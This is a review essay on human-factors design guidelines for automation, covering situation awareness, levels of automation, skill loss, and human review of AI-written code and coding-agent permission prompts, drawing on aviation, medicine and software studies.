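# Design guidelines for automation: routine tasks, information before decisions, and transparent systems

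## The three recommendations and the problem they answer

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and automation has been one of its main subjects since airlines, power stations and factories began handing control to computers. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing by itself something that a person used to do. Little of it runs unattended. An airliner on autopilot still has pilots, and an automated chemical plant still has control room staff. These people, called operators, are expected to step in when the machine fails.

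Research on operators has led to three recommendations for designers. They should automate mainly routine tasks, prefer automation that gathers and interprets information over automation that chooses what to do, and make the system's state easy to notice and its behaviour easy to understand.

Suppose software on a hospital ward does four jobs in a row. It flags abnormal symptoms, combines them into a likely diagnosis, proposes a treatment, and runs the infusion pump that delivers the drug. The first two jobs are information automation, because a physician who has the flags and the diagnosis must still decide what to do about them. Proposing the treatment is decision automation, which calls for caution under the guidelines. Holding a drip at a fixed rate for hours is among the most routine work on a ward, so the pump seems a good candidate for automation, provided that a nurse can tell at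 a glance which mode it is in (a mode is a setting that determines how the system will behave), whether the rate has changed, and why.

The pump also shows that the advice about routine tasks and the advice about decisions can conflict. Running the pump is routine, but it also means carrying out an action, which is at the decision end of the scale. In practice, it matters who chose the dose. If the physician did, the pump has only taken over tedious work, but if the pump acts directly on the software's proposal, the patient receives the drug without any person having made a decision.

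### What happens to an operator who only watches

All three recommendations address the difficulty operators have in maintaining the situation awareness they need when a machine does the task. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People get much of this from doing a task by hand, but when they watch a machine do it they have to get it by looking, and they often don't look enough. The FAA says in the discussion attached to one of its rules that operators cannot sustain awareness of a system passively.

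The problem appears when the automation fails. According to Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), an operator who has learned to rely on the system must suddenly detect the failure, work out the current situation and its implications, and then recover, in some jobs with very little time. Operators who have lost track of the task, whom researchers call "out of the loop", are slower at each of these steps. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a project report that reviews this research, says they take longer to determine what has failed, decide whether to intervene, and find the right action. The report also describes a 2012 flight simulator study in which Berberian and colleagues varied how much the autopilot helped. Pilots felt less in control of their own actions as the help increased. This finding concerns how pilots felt, so it is only indirect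 evidence that relying on automation makes it harder to take over.

Complacency and automation bias make the problem worse. Complacency is too little monitoring of automation that has usually worked, such as when a nurse stops glancing at the pump. Automation bias is following automated advice instead of checking, such as when a physician signs off a wrong diagnosis without reading the chart. It leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss what the system did not flag (errors of omission). Skills also fade, and Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder.

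Mica Endsley, the researcher most closely associated with situation awareness, named the overall pattern the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017). The conundrum is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know the critical information and be able to take over manually. The part about reliability and robustness is the uncomfortable one, because engineers would normally expect to fix a problem with automation by making the automation better.

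A better system can still reduce harm despite the conundrum. Let *p* be the chance that the automation fails on a given job, *m* the chance that the operator then misses the failure or botches the takeover, and *C* the loss when that happens. The expected loss per job is *p* × *m* × *C*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upgrade cuts *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and that the operator, now less vigilant, mishandles 50% of failures, up from 10%. The expected loss still halves, from 0.001*C* to 0.0005*C*. Even an operator who missed every failure would only return the loss to its original level, assuming that *C* stays the same and nobody takes more risks with the better system. But a safety plan that still assumes the operator handles nine failures in ten is now badly wrong, because the operator mishandles half of them.

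Such plans are common enough that regulators warn about them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) writes that both the organisations deploying an automated decision-making system and the people it affects may assume that human overseers will inevitably detect any anomaly. The EDPS believes this assumption itself encourages overreliance.

Endsley's human-autonomy system oversight model uses attention, trust and engagement to explain why people supervise a machine less well when it is more reliable. Attention is the simplest of the three. Watching for something that almost never happens is boring, and pilots in a 1998 Australian survey, which Gawron summarises, listed falling asleep from boredom among the problems of automated cockpits.

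Trust directs attention: people check less on what they believe will work. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, lists the things that feed trust, and they include the system's actual reliability, its reliability as the operator perceives it, and how recently it last failed. Her figures for self-driving cars show how long the quiet stretches can become. The cars that Google and its successor Waymo tested in California covered 1,244 miles per disengagement (a handover from the software to the test driver) in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. A supervisor who sees thousands of uneventful miles has good grounds for relaxing. Human drivers, by her figures, went about 490,000 miles between crashes, so the record that seemed so reassuring from the driver's seat was still far too short to show that the car could do without a driver. (A disengagement is not a crash, and many would have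 ended harmlessly.)

An operator who distrusts a good system loses its benefits, so less trust is not always better. Designers want operators' trust to match what the system can do in the situation at hand. Operators do not learn to match their trust this way well from experience alone, partly because, as the FAA notes, users find it harder to regain trust after a failure than to form it in the first place.

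Engagement is a separate problem, because an operator can look at the right display and still not take it in. Planning an action and carrying it out forces a person to process the situation. Supervising means observing what another controller does and agreeing or disagreeing, which engages the person less. Automation can also remove cues that the operator used to get without effort. Gawron cites Vakil and Hansman (2000), who found that an aircraft's automation can hide physical limits from the pilots, such as the time the engines need to spool up.

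These causes need different remedies, which is probably why the advice has several parts. A conspicuous warning helps an operator who was looking elsewhere. It helps much less when the operator was looking at the screen without thinking about it, and then it may be better to leave the choice of action to the operator. Explaining what the system is doing mostly affects trust, because it gives the operator something besides a run of past successes to judge the system by.

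### Four stages and ten levels

To identify which automation is risky, we need to describe it in more detail than "on" or "off". The older approach was to divide work by comparing the abilities of people and machines. In 1951 Paul Fitts drew up eleven statements about what each does better, and for decades designers used similar lists to decide who should get each function. This method assumes that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the job. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth, because an operator whose manual task goes to a machine gains the new task of supervising it, which Fitts's list didn't include.

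Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, started from that criticism. They asked which part of the work the machine does, and distinguished four, which later researchers usually call stages:

1. Information acquisition: sensing and registering data. In air traffic control this can be an electronic flight strip that highlights a problem with an aircraft.
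2. Information analysis: drawing inferences from the data. One controllers' display projects the approach path of one aircraft onto the path of another that is landing on a converging runway, which spares the controller from doing the geometry mentally.
3. Decision and action selection: generating options and choosing among them. A ground proximity warning system recommends a manoeuvre to the pilot.
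4. Action implementation: carrying out the choice. Once a controller has decided to hand an aircraft over to the next sector, software can do the handover.

Information automation covers acquisition and analysis, and decision automation covers selection and implementation. In the hospital, these four stages correspond, in order, to the flag, the diagnosis, the treatment proposal and the pump. Health care has adopted the scheme. For example, Patient Safety Learning publishes principles for automation under which designers should be clear about which of the four functions a machine will perform for each task, and under what conditions.

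Within a stage the machine can do more or less of the work. The usual yardstick for this goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, who proposed ten levels of automation in 1978. The version in *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology*, which follows a later restatement by Sheridan, comes to this:

| Level | Division of work |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The person does everything without help |
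| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it |
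| 10 | The computer acts alone and takes no account of the person |

The steps between levels vary in size. The effect of doing nothing reverses between levels 5 and 6. If a nurse is called away before responding to the software, the drug stays in the pump at level 5 but flows at level 6. Because attention tends to lapse when people monitor a system, that one step may matter more than the three before it. Levels 7 to 9 give the machine the same authority and differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so the scale mixes control and feedback, which a designer can vary separately.

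The scale also fits decisions much better than it fits sensing or analysis, which is one reason to assign a level to each stage. Another is that a single level for the whole system would hide differences between stages. The hospital software could acquire data fully automatically, offer its diagnosis as one suggestion, and list treatments without ranking them. The stages are fairly independent, so a physician can choose a treatment unaided after an automated diagnosis, or enter her own diagnosis and let the software propose the treatment. But a system that makes decisions without human approval must also act without it.

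Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to use the scheme in a loop. The designer picks a task, identifies the stage, chooses a level, and then evaluates the result, primarily by its effects on human performance and secondarily by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. If the design does badly, the designer repeats the process. One weakness is that the effects on people are considered during evaluation, when a team may already have spent most of its money. Another is that people treat higher levels as goals to work toward. Sheridan has rejected that reading. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he wrote in 2018 that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation", and that he named the US road safety agency's categories for automated cars as levels that do not suit their context.

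### Saying that one system is more automated than another

Much of the evidence on automation compares more automation with less, so "more" needs a definition. Researchers use the degree of automation, which is higher when a system has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a higher level and a later stage. The measure is ordinal, so it ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are.

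It also leaves some pairs of systems unranked. Suppose hospital A buys software that works out a diagnosis and enters it in the record without consulting anyone, which is a high level of automation at the analysis stage. Hospital B buys software that lists every permissible treatment and leaves the choice to the physician, which is a low level at the decision stage. B's system works at a later stage, but A's does more of the work within its stage. Ranking them would require knowing how many levels are equivalent to one stage, and nobody has a defensible way of measuring that.

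This gap matters because designers often have to choose between a strong analysis and a weak recommendation. The preference for information automation seems to favour hospital A. But a physician who reads a finished diagnosis may think less than one who has to pick from a list, and we cannot tell from the degree of automation which of them is further out of the loop. None of the 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis compared a pair like this.

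For the pairs that have an order, the standard claim is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens return-to-manual performance. Routine performance is how well the operator and machine do together while the automation works. Return-to-manual performance is how well the operator does the task alone after the automation fails. Researchers call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

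Automating routine tasks does not always reduce workload. A 1962 simulator study by Ekstrom, which Gawron cites, found that more automation reduced two pilots' workload, but Ephrath found in 1980 that autopilots did not bring workload at touchdown below its level in manual flight. According to a U.S. Air Force report, one known difficulty of automation is that decision aids can make people slower to decide, often without making their decisions as accurate as the designers had hoped.

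### Where the recommendations come from

Most of the early material came from aviation. Edwards, reviewing aircraft automation in 1976, complained of a tendency to automate subsystems wherever possible, whether or not it was desirable. A year later he proposed questions for designers that are still useful, including whether a pilot's control suffers when an equipment failure suddenly brings the pilot into the loop. Wiener and Curry (1980) listed advantages of automation, such as relief from routine operations and more precise handling of them, alongside problems such as errors induced by the automation itself and loss of proficiency in manual control.

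Charles Billings, of NASA's Ames Research Center, developed these observations into a design philosophy called human-centred automation. He set it out in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) and again in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996), where he drew on operational experience with highly automated aircraft and on the incidents and few serious accidents involving them. Much of his thinking reached designers as rules. FAA researchers had already revised the automation chapter of the agency's 1996 design guide, and the 2003 standard credits Billings with a large share of its general requirements. Under these requirements, automation must not remove the user from command, and users must have an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Systems must behave predictably, so that users know what to expect and can recognise when something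 is wrong. They should also keep users informed of the system's mode, intent, function and output.

One rule that the FAA takes from Billings permits automation only where it improves system performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. The rule makes more sense as a burden of proof than as a literal ban. The designer has to show that the gain is real and that the operator can still do the job. Nobody designs aircraft by the literal rule, which would forbid most automation, since under the conundrum operators lose some awareness almost every time a machine takes on more.

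The advice on noticing and understanding also comes from pilots' complaints. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list typical ones, such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?", and attribute them partly to mode changes that lack salience, meaning that people notice them only if they look for them. In her 2018 presentation, Endsley turned the complaints into requirements that operators be able to see what the system is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. Researchers now commonly call all three transparency, although she uses that word only for the "why" and calls the others understandability and predictability.

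Endsley's 2017 paper is the obvious place to look for the recommendations side by side. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which publishes the journal, summarised her guidelines in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016). By that summary, autonomous systems should be:

- used only where necessary, so that people stay engaged
- consistent
- focused on improving awareness by integrating information
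- mapped to users' goals and mental models
- salient, so that transitions to the human are highly obvious
- transparent, in the sense of understandable and predictable
- free of needless complexity

The society's summary names both salience and transparency. Its item on integrating information implies a preference for information over decisions, though nothing in the summary warns against automated decisions. The summary does not mention routine tasks. The closest item, automation only where necessary, is a different rule, because plenty of routine work does not need automating and some work that is far from routine does. For example, a pilot about to fly into the ground may not have time to decide anything. The society introduces the seven items with "among other things", so the full guidelines may still cover routine tasks.

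On this evidence, the three recommendations are best treated as a set that grew from several sources. The advice on salience and transparency is the easiest to trace, from accident reports and pilots' complaints through Billings and the FAA to Endsley. The preference for information automation could take its present form only after researchers had separated analysis from decision. The advice on routine tasks has the weakest precedent in these documents. Wiener and Curry counted relief from routine operations as a benefit of automation, but that is weaker than advising designers to automate only routine work.

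## Automating routine tasks

Automating routine tasks sounds like the safest of the three recommendations, which may be why few people have defined "routine". The word can mean that a task comes up often, that little can go wrong in it, or that someone has already decided what to do. Everyday examples usually fit all three meanings, so the differences become clear only when a task is routine in one sense but not in another.

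### Three meanings of "routine"

Some tasks are routine because operators do them often and follow rules that someone could write down. A hospital pharmacist who renews repeat prescriptions, for example, makes the same few checks dozens of times a day.

Other tasks are routine because people understand the situation well and a mistake does little harm. The FAA's standard allows high levels of automation for such tasks, which involve "relatively little uncertainty and risk". For riskier tasks, it allows automation to do no more than suggest an action.

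"Routine" can also mean that the task is only to carry out an action somebody has already chosen, as when the hospital pump delivers a dose that a physician has set. This is execution, the action implementation stage of the four-stage model.

Tasks that are routine in only one of these ways can still be good candidates for automation, and a task doesn't have to be frequent to be automated safely. An emergency reactor shutdown is rare and a mistake could be disastrous, but once the operator has ordered it, a machine can carry out the fixed steps faster than a person. Converting a hospital's old furniture inventories to a new file format happens only once, but a machine can do it because an error wouldn't hurt anyone.

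Designers should worry most about frequent tasks with rare, dangerous exceptions. Suppose one prescription renewal in 10,000 is for a patient who has started another drug that interacts badly with the first, and the harm costs €100,000. Suppose also that software makes a clerical mistake in one renewal in 100, at a cost of €5 in staff time. If the software misses every interaction, the average cost per renewal is €10 from interactions and €0.05 from clerical mistakes, so the rare cases account for almost all of the expected loss. A trial of 1,000 renewals would have about a 90% chance of including none of these cases, so dangerous software could easily pass it.

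When a routine task is automated, people can miss the exceptions, as two aviation cases show. Pilots use a checklist to set the flaps and slats before every take-off. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) recounts the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, whose crew had not set them properly. The crew relied on an automatic warning to catch such a mistake and did not check by hand, but the warning failed. Only one person on board survived. The paper also describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot kept the aircraft straight and level, a routine task, by compensating for an engine that was gradually failing. The pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot itself gave out, and the jet fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew recovered it.

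### The argument for automating routine work

The recommendation to automate routine tasks has three premises: machines do these tasks reliably, errors in them have minor consequences, and the operator still does the thinking that maintains situation awareness.

Each premise is plausible under a different meaning of "routine." Machines tend to be reliable at frequent work, because designers have rules to program and plenty of cases to test. Errors in low-risk work do little harm, more or less by definition. The operator still does the thinking if the machine only carries out actions. An argument that moves between these meanings holds only for tasks that are frequent, low-risk and limited to execution. A pump giving saline at the rate a physician has set probably qualifies. If the pump gives a strong opioid instead, its job is the same, but the task no longer qualifies because an error could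 kill the patient.

A designer can check reliability and the consequences of errors for a particular task. The premise about thinking is a general claim about people and is much less certain. It assumes that operators stay aware of a situation by deciding what to do, and that carrying out the decision adds little to that awareness. It also assumes that operators freed from the tedious part will spend the time they gain thinking about the task.

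### Endsley and Kaber's experiments

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested combinations of human and machine work on 30 people. Endsley and Kaber's 1997 paper describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. University students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the deadline. There were always more boxes than they could eliminate, so they needed a strategy.

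Endsley and Kaber divided the work into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They then defined ten levels of automation, which differ from Sheridan and Verplank's ten because they assign each function separately. The person monitors alone at level 1, the computer monitors alone at level 10, and they share the monitoring at every level between. The other functions go as follows:

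| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
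| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Action support and batch processing are the levels of automation closest to automating execution alone. At both levels, the student decides which boxes to eliminate and in what order. With action support, the student eliminates them one at a time with the computer's help, while batch processing lets the student queue several for the computer to process.

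Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed at three random moments, and the student had to work manually for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen at three random moments and asked questions to measure what the student had perceived, understood and expected to happen next.

Help with implementation improved routine performance the most. Students dealt with considerably more boxes under action support and batch processing than under manual control, and more than at levels of automation that also helped with strategy. When the person and computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suggested in 1997 that sharing the task may have overloaded people. The result raises doubts about a common design in which the machine offers suggestions and the person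 adds to them.

The ranking of automation levels depends on which outcome a designer measures. The fewest boxes reached the deadline under two levels, rigid system and automated decision making, in which the computer took part in generating the options. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid overlooking patients might therefore prefer a different level from one that wants to treat more of them.

When the automation failed, students who had been queuing boxes in advance, under either batch processing or automated decision making, took longer to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes afterwards. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to students thinking about future boxes and missing what was happening on the screen. Students who had still done some of the implementation themselves recovered better. Batch processing, which automated execution completely but left every decision to the student,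 therefore gave one of the best results while the system worked and one of the worst when it failed. This routine-failure trade-off is evidence against the idea that making the decisions is enough to keep an operator in the loop.

The results on situation awareness are even stronger evidence against that idea. Awareness differed between levels only on the questions about understanding, such as which boxes had priority. Students understood the situation better when the computer did the selecting or shared it than when they selected for themselves, including under manual control. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that selecting took time students needed for looking at the boxes.

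But these students were busy the whole time. They had too many boxes to deal with in ten minutes, so anything that saved effort left more time to look. A control room operator on a quiet night shift has too little to do, and taking a decision away from someone already bored might not improve awareness at all. The failures were also frequent and lasted only a minute, so we can infer little from the experiment about an operator who has seen no failure for a year.

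Kaber and Endsley added a second task in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (2004) and varied how long the automation was on. The experiment seems to be the one in Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, in which 30 participants worked on a dynamic control task while monitoring a gauge. The dissertation compares batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation. The automation ran for 20, 40 or 60% of the task time, with manual control in between, and the researchers compared these schedules with fully manual and fully automated control.

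Batch processing again gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels gave higher situation awareness but neither better performance nor lower workload, so a designer can't assume that more awareness will improve performance while the automation works. The time spent under automation mattered more for the gauge, which participants monitored better when the main task was automated for longer. This supports the simplest reason for automating routine work, which is that it frees people to attend to something else. Batch processing did not perform best on the schedule that was best overall, so the benefits were not additive.

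### Rules for dividing a task

The FAA has several rules about which work to automate. Under rule 3.11.3, designers should automate only functions that machines perform well, and leave people the functions that people perform better. Taken alone, this rule is close to Fitts's method of comparing abilities, and both ignore how automation changes the rest of the job.

Under Rule 3.11.4, designers should automate a "behavioral module" entirely or leave all of it to the person. A module is a set of actions practised together so often that people perform them automatically, with very little effort. For example, an experienced driver changes gear by pressing the clutch, moving the lever and releasing the clutch without thinking about any of it. If a car worked the clutch but left the lever to the driver, it would break up the sequence, and the driver would have to think about changing gear again.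 The FAA, citing Vortac and colleagues (1996), says that automating only part of a module does not improve performance and may worsen it.

This rule makes sense for over-learned actions, but not for every task. Endsley and Kaber found that person and computer did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The rule probably doesn't explain this result, because thinking up a strategy for unfamiliar boxes is not an over-learned action. Action support, which split the implementation between person and computer, did well in normal running and left students better able to recover than batch processing, which gave all of the implementation to the computer. The students were new to the task, so they had no modules for the split to break up. Because experienced operators have many, the designer may have to choose between dividing their work smoothly and keeping them in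 practice.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) concludes more cautiously that the benefits of dividing a task depend on the context and on how the designer divides it. It calls automating whenever feasible a poor rule that may even harm people's ability to respond. This is especially relevant to routine work, which is usually the most feasible to automate.

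Under FAA rule 3.11.5, people should do the tasks that take place in an unpredictable environment and require flexibility and adaptability. This is the closest the FAA comes to saying that machines should do routine tasks. The rule helps with the prescription example, where a renewal is predictable until the patient's other drugs change. But the same task can be predictable on most days and unpredictable on a few. Designers often let the machine do the task under stated conditions and hand it back to a person when those conditions no longer hold. The person then gets the task only when it has become hard, and may not have done it for months.

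### Bainbridge's objection

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) centres on this problem. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving them an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor the machine and take over from it, using skills and knowledge they built up by doing the easy parts every day. People recall knowledge more readily when they use it often, so an operator who takes over after a long gap will be slower and clumsier than one who never stopped. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

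Kaber and Endsley add that it is hard to train people for the fragments of work that remain after automation. Automating routine tasks can also reduce workload at the wrong time, since these tasks often fill quiet periods. The FAA warns designers against reducing workload that is already low, and gives the example of an autopilot that a pilot can engage during cruise.

One reply to Bainbridge is to give operators the practice in some other way. The FAA says that users should receive backup training in any task that automation replaces. It also cites laboratory experiments in which people alternated between manual and automated control for short periods, such as ten minutes each, without loss of performance. Bainbridge herself recommended regular spells of manual control, and simulators where that was not possible. This practice takes time that the automation was supposed to save, and a simulator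 can only reproduce failures that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge concluded that a system that hardly ever needs an operator may need the largest investment in training.

Another response is to let operators lose the skill. Few people miss being able to extract square roots by hand. If a machine is reliable enough and a second machine can take over from it, the expected loss may be lower without a skilled person in reserve. This is reasonable for some tasks, provided the safety plan no longer relies on the operator. The FAA rules it out where a person must recover from an emergency. A system may not rely so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has degraded, that its users can no longer recover safely.

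Whether either reply is needed depends on which skills fade and how fast. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

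The study both qualifies and strengthens Bainbridge's objection. Physical control, the part of flying most like execution, held up well, which supports automating execution. But the cognitive skills, which operators were supposed to keep, held up less well. Casner and colleagues also asked pilots what they were thinking about during the flights, and those whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Evidently, pilots who had time to think about the flight did not always do so. Sixteen pilots is a small group, and nobody had measured their skills before they began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Its results fit a training rule the FAA adopted in 2003, which puts problem-solving and interaction with the automation ahead of physical skills.

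During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a system. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

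That is a large drop for so short a time, and it would be worrying if the AI caused it. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a busier clinic or a different mix of patients could explain some of the change. Three months also seems short for experienced doctors to lose a perceptual skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark something, which could be easier to reverse. Either way, return-to-manual performance fell after exposure to information automation, the kind that the guidelines prefer. Looking for adenomas is also routine only in that doctors do it often, since missing one can be fatal.

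### Checking what AI has written

For an accountant or a programmer, the manual task that remains is often checking. AI now drafts text and writes code that people used to produce themselves, and somebody is supposed to read the result before it goes out. Handing over the work saves time if checking and the expected repairs take less time than doing it by hand. In an invented example, writing a piece of code by hand takes an hour, checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes, and one version in five needs 50 minutes of repair. Checking and repair then take 25 minutes on average. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which programmers using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

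The calculation changes when one person saves the hour and another spends the 15 minutes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another developer normally reviews before it is merged. In records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The paper's more cautious estimate, which compares developers within the same month, attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

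The company did not confine AI to routine work. Maintenance, such as updating dependencies and writing tests, grew at about the same rate as pull requests overall, while new features and bug fixes grew faster. Reviewers had to cope with all of it. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. He and colleagues report these changes in review:

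| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Bainbridge had predicted something similar. If a company uses a machine because it works faster than people, people can't check its work step by step at that speed and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

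So far, the share of the company's changes that developers later reversed has not risen, and AI-authored changes have not been followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss defects nobody has reversed, incidents, and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed. The evidence is therefore mildly reassuring about routine performance, but it does not show whether the reviewers could still find a serious flaw that the automated review had missed.

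Less commenting could mean that reviewers had too much to read. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by the same 400 reviewers of AI-written pull requests in open-source projects, using 11,429 reviews in total. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first and latest reviews, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient about everything.

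Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, with reviewers looking less carefully after many uneventful reviews. However, they did not measure code quality, and the AI systems were updated during those months, so better code could also explain the additional approvals and fewer comments. Even the later approval rate was only 36.8%, so reviewers were hardly approving code automatically.

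AI agents run commands and edit files as well as writing text, and many ask permission before acting. Approving these requests becomes a frequent task. It resembles the prescription example because most requests are harmless, but an occasional one could delete data or expose a password. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A high approval rate can therefore come from habit or fatigue, and a company that interprets it as growing trust might give the agent more freedom on poor evidence.

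Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Those actions could include ones that need little attention, such as reading a harmless file. The developers were also volunteers describing their own habits, so the figure is not a measured approval rate. Still, carefully reviewing code can't make up for carelessly approving actions, because an agent can expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code.

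Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of practices that concerned them, approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Most developers said that agents had lightened their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses they asked for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. A careless approval does less harm when the developer can undo the action, even if the developer never gets better at reading the prompts.

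## The line between information and decisions

Information automation describes a situation, while decision automation proposes, narrows down or carries out actions. This difference is enough to classify most systems, but it doesn't show how much choice the operator has left. The preference for information automation is meant to protect that choice.

A designer can test whether an output informs a decision or makes it by imagining two competent operators who both believe the output completely. If they could still reasonably do different things, the choice is theirs. Otherwise, the machine has in effect decided, even if its output only describes the world.

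### Hard cases

A ground proximity warning that tells a pilot to pull up is decision automation. If it announced only that there was ground close ahead, it would be information automation, but any competent pilot who believed it would still pull up. Either way, the pilot has to notice the alarm, judge whether it is false, and fly the manoeuvre. The wording may affect that judgement a little, since a pilot can check a claim about the ground against the altimeter and the view outside. The FAA advises against decision aids when the solution is obvious or one option clearly dominates. By that advice the order to pull up is unnecessary, though a pilot with only seconds to react may still do better with an order.

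Whether a diagnosis implies a treatment depends on the disease. If software reports anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, it has practically prescribed adrenaline, and the physician only has to confirm the diagnosis and give the right dose. If it reports early prostate cancer, she still has to make nearly all of the decision, because surgery, radiotherapy and careful monitoring can each be reasonable, and she has to find out what the patient wants. Both reports come from the analysis stage, so a hospital would have to go through the diagnoses to tell how much of the decision it is handing over.

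Ranked lists are harder to classify as information or decisions, and the FAA has rules for both kinds. It says that information automation should prioritise long lists of information or tasks, and that decision aids should present alternatives in a recommended order. The distinction depends on what the machine ranks and by what measure. A list of treatments, best first, is a recommendation, while a list of patients by blood pressure is information and a list of patients by "urgency" is somewhere in between.

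*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (US National Research Council, 1998) classifies a priority score calculated from the time until two aircraft would meet as information automation. But a controller who works down a list ranked by that score lets the ranking determine which aircraft she deals with first. She still has to judge whether the score measures what matters at the moment. She can do that if it reflects only time, and can override it if she knows that one of the pilots has already begun to turn. If the score also includes hidden weights for fuel and delays, she can't really check it.

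A risk score becomes a decision when somebody attaches a threshold to it. Suppose software estimates the probability *p* that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *C* the harm of treating one who does not, measured in the same units. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

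If the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is nine times the harm of treating one who does not, the physician should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the benefit and the harm were equal. Whoever programs the threshold is therefore making a value judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a needless treatment.

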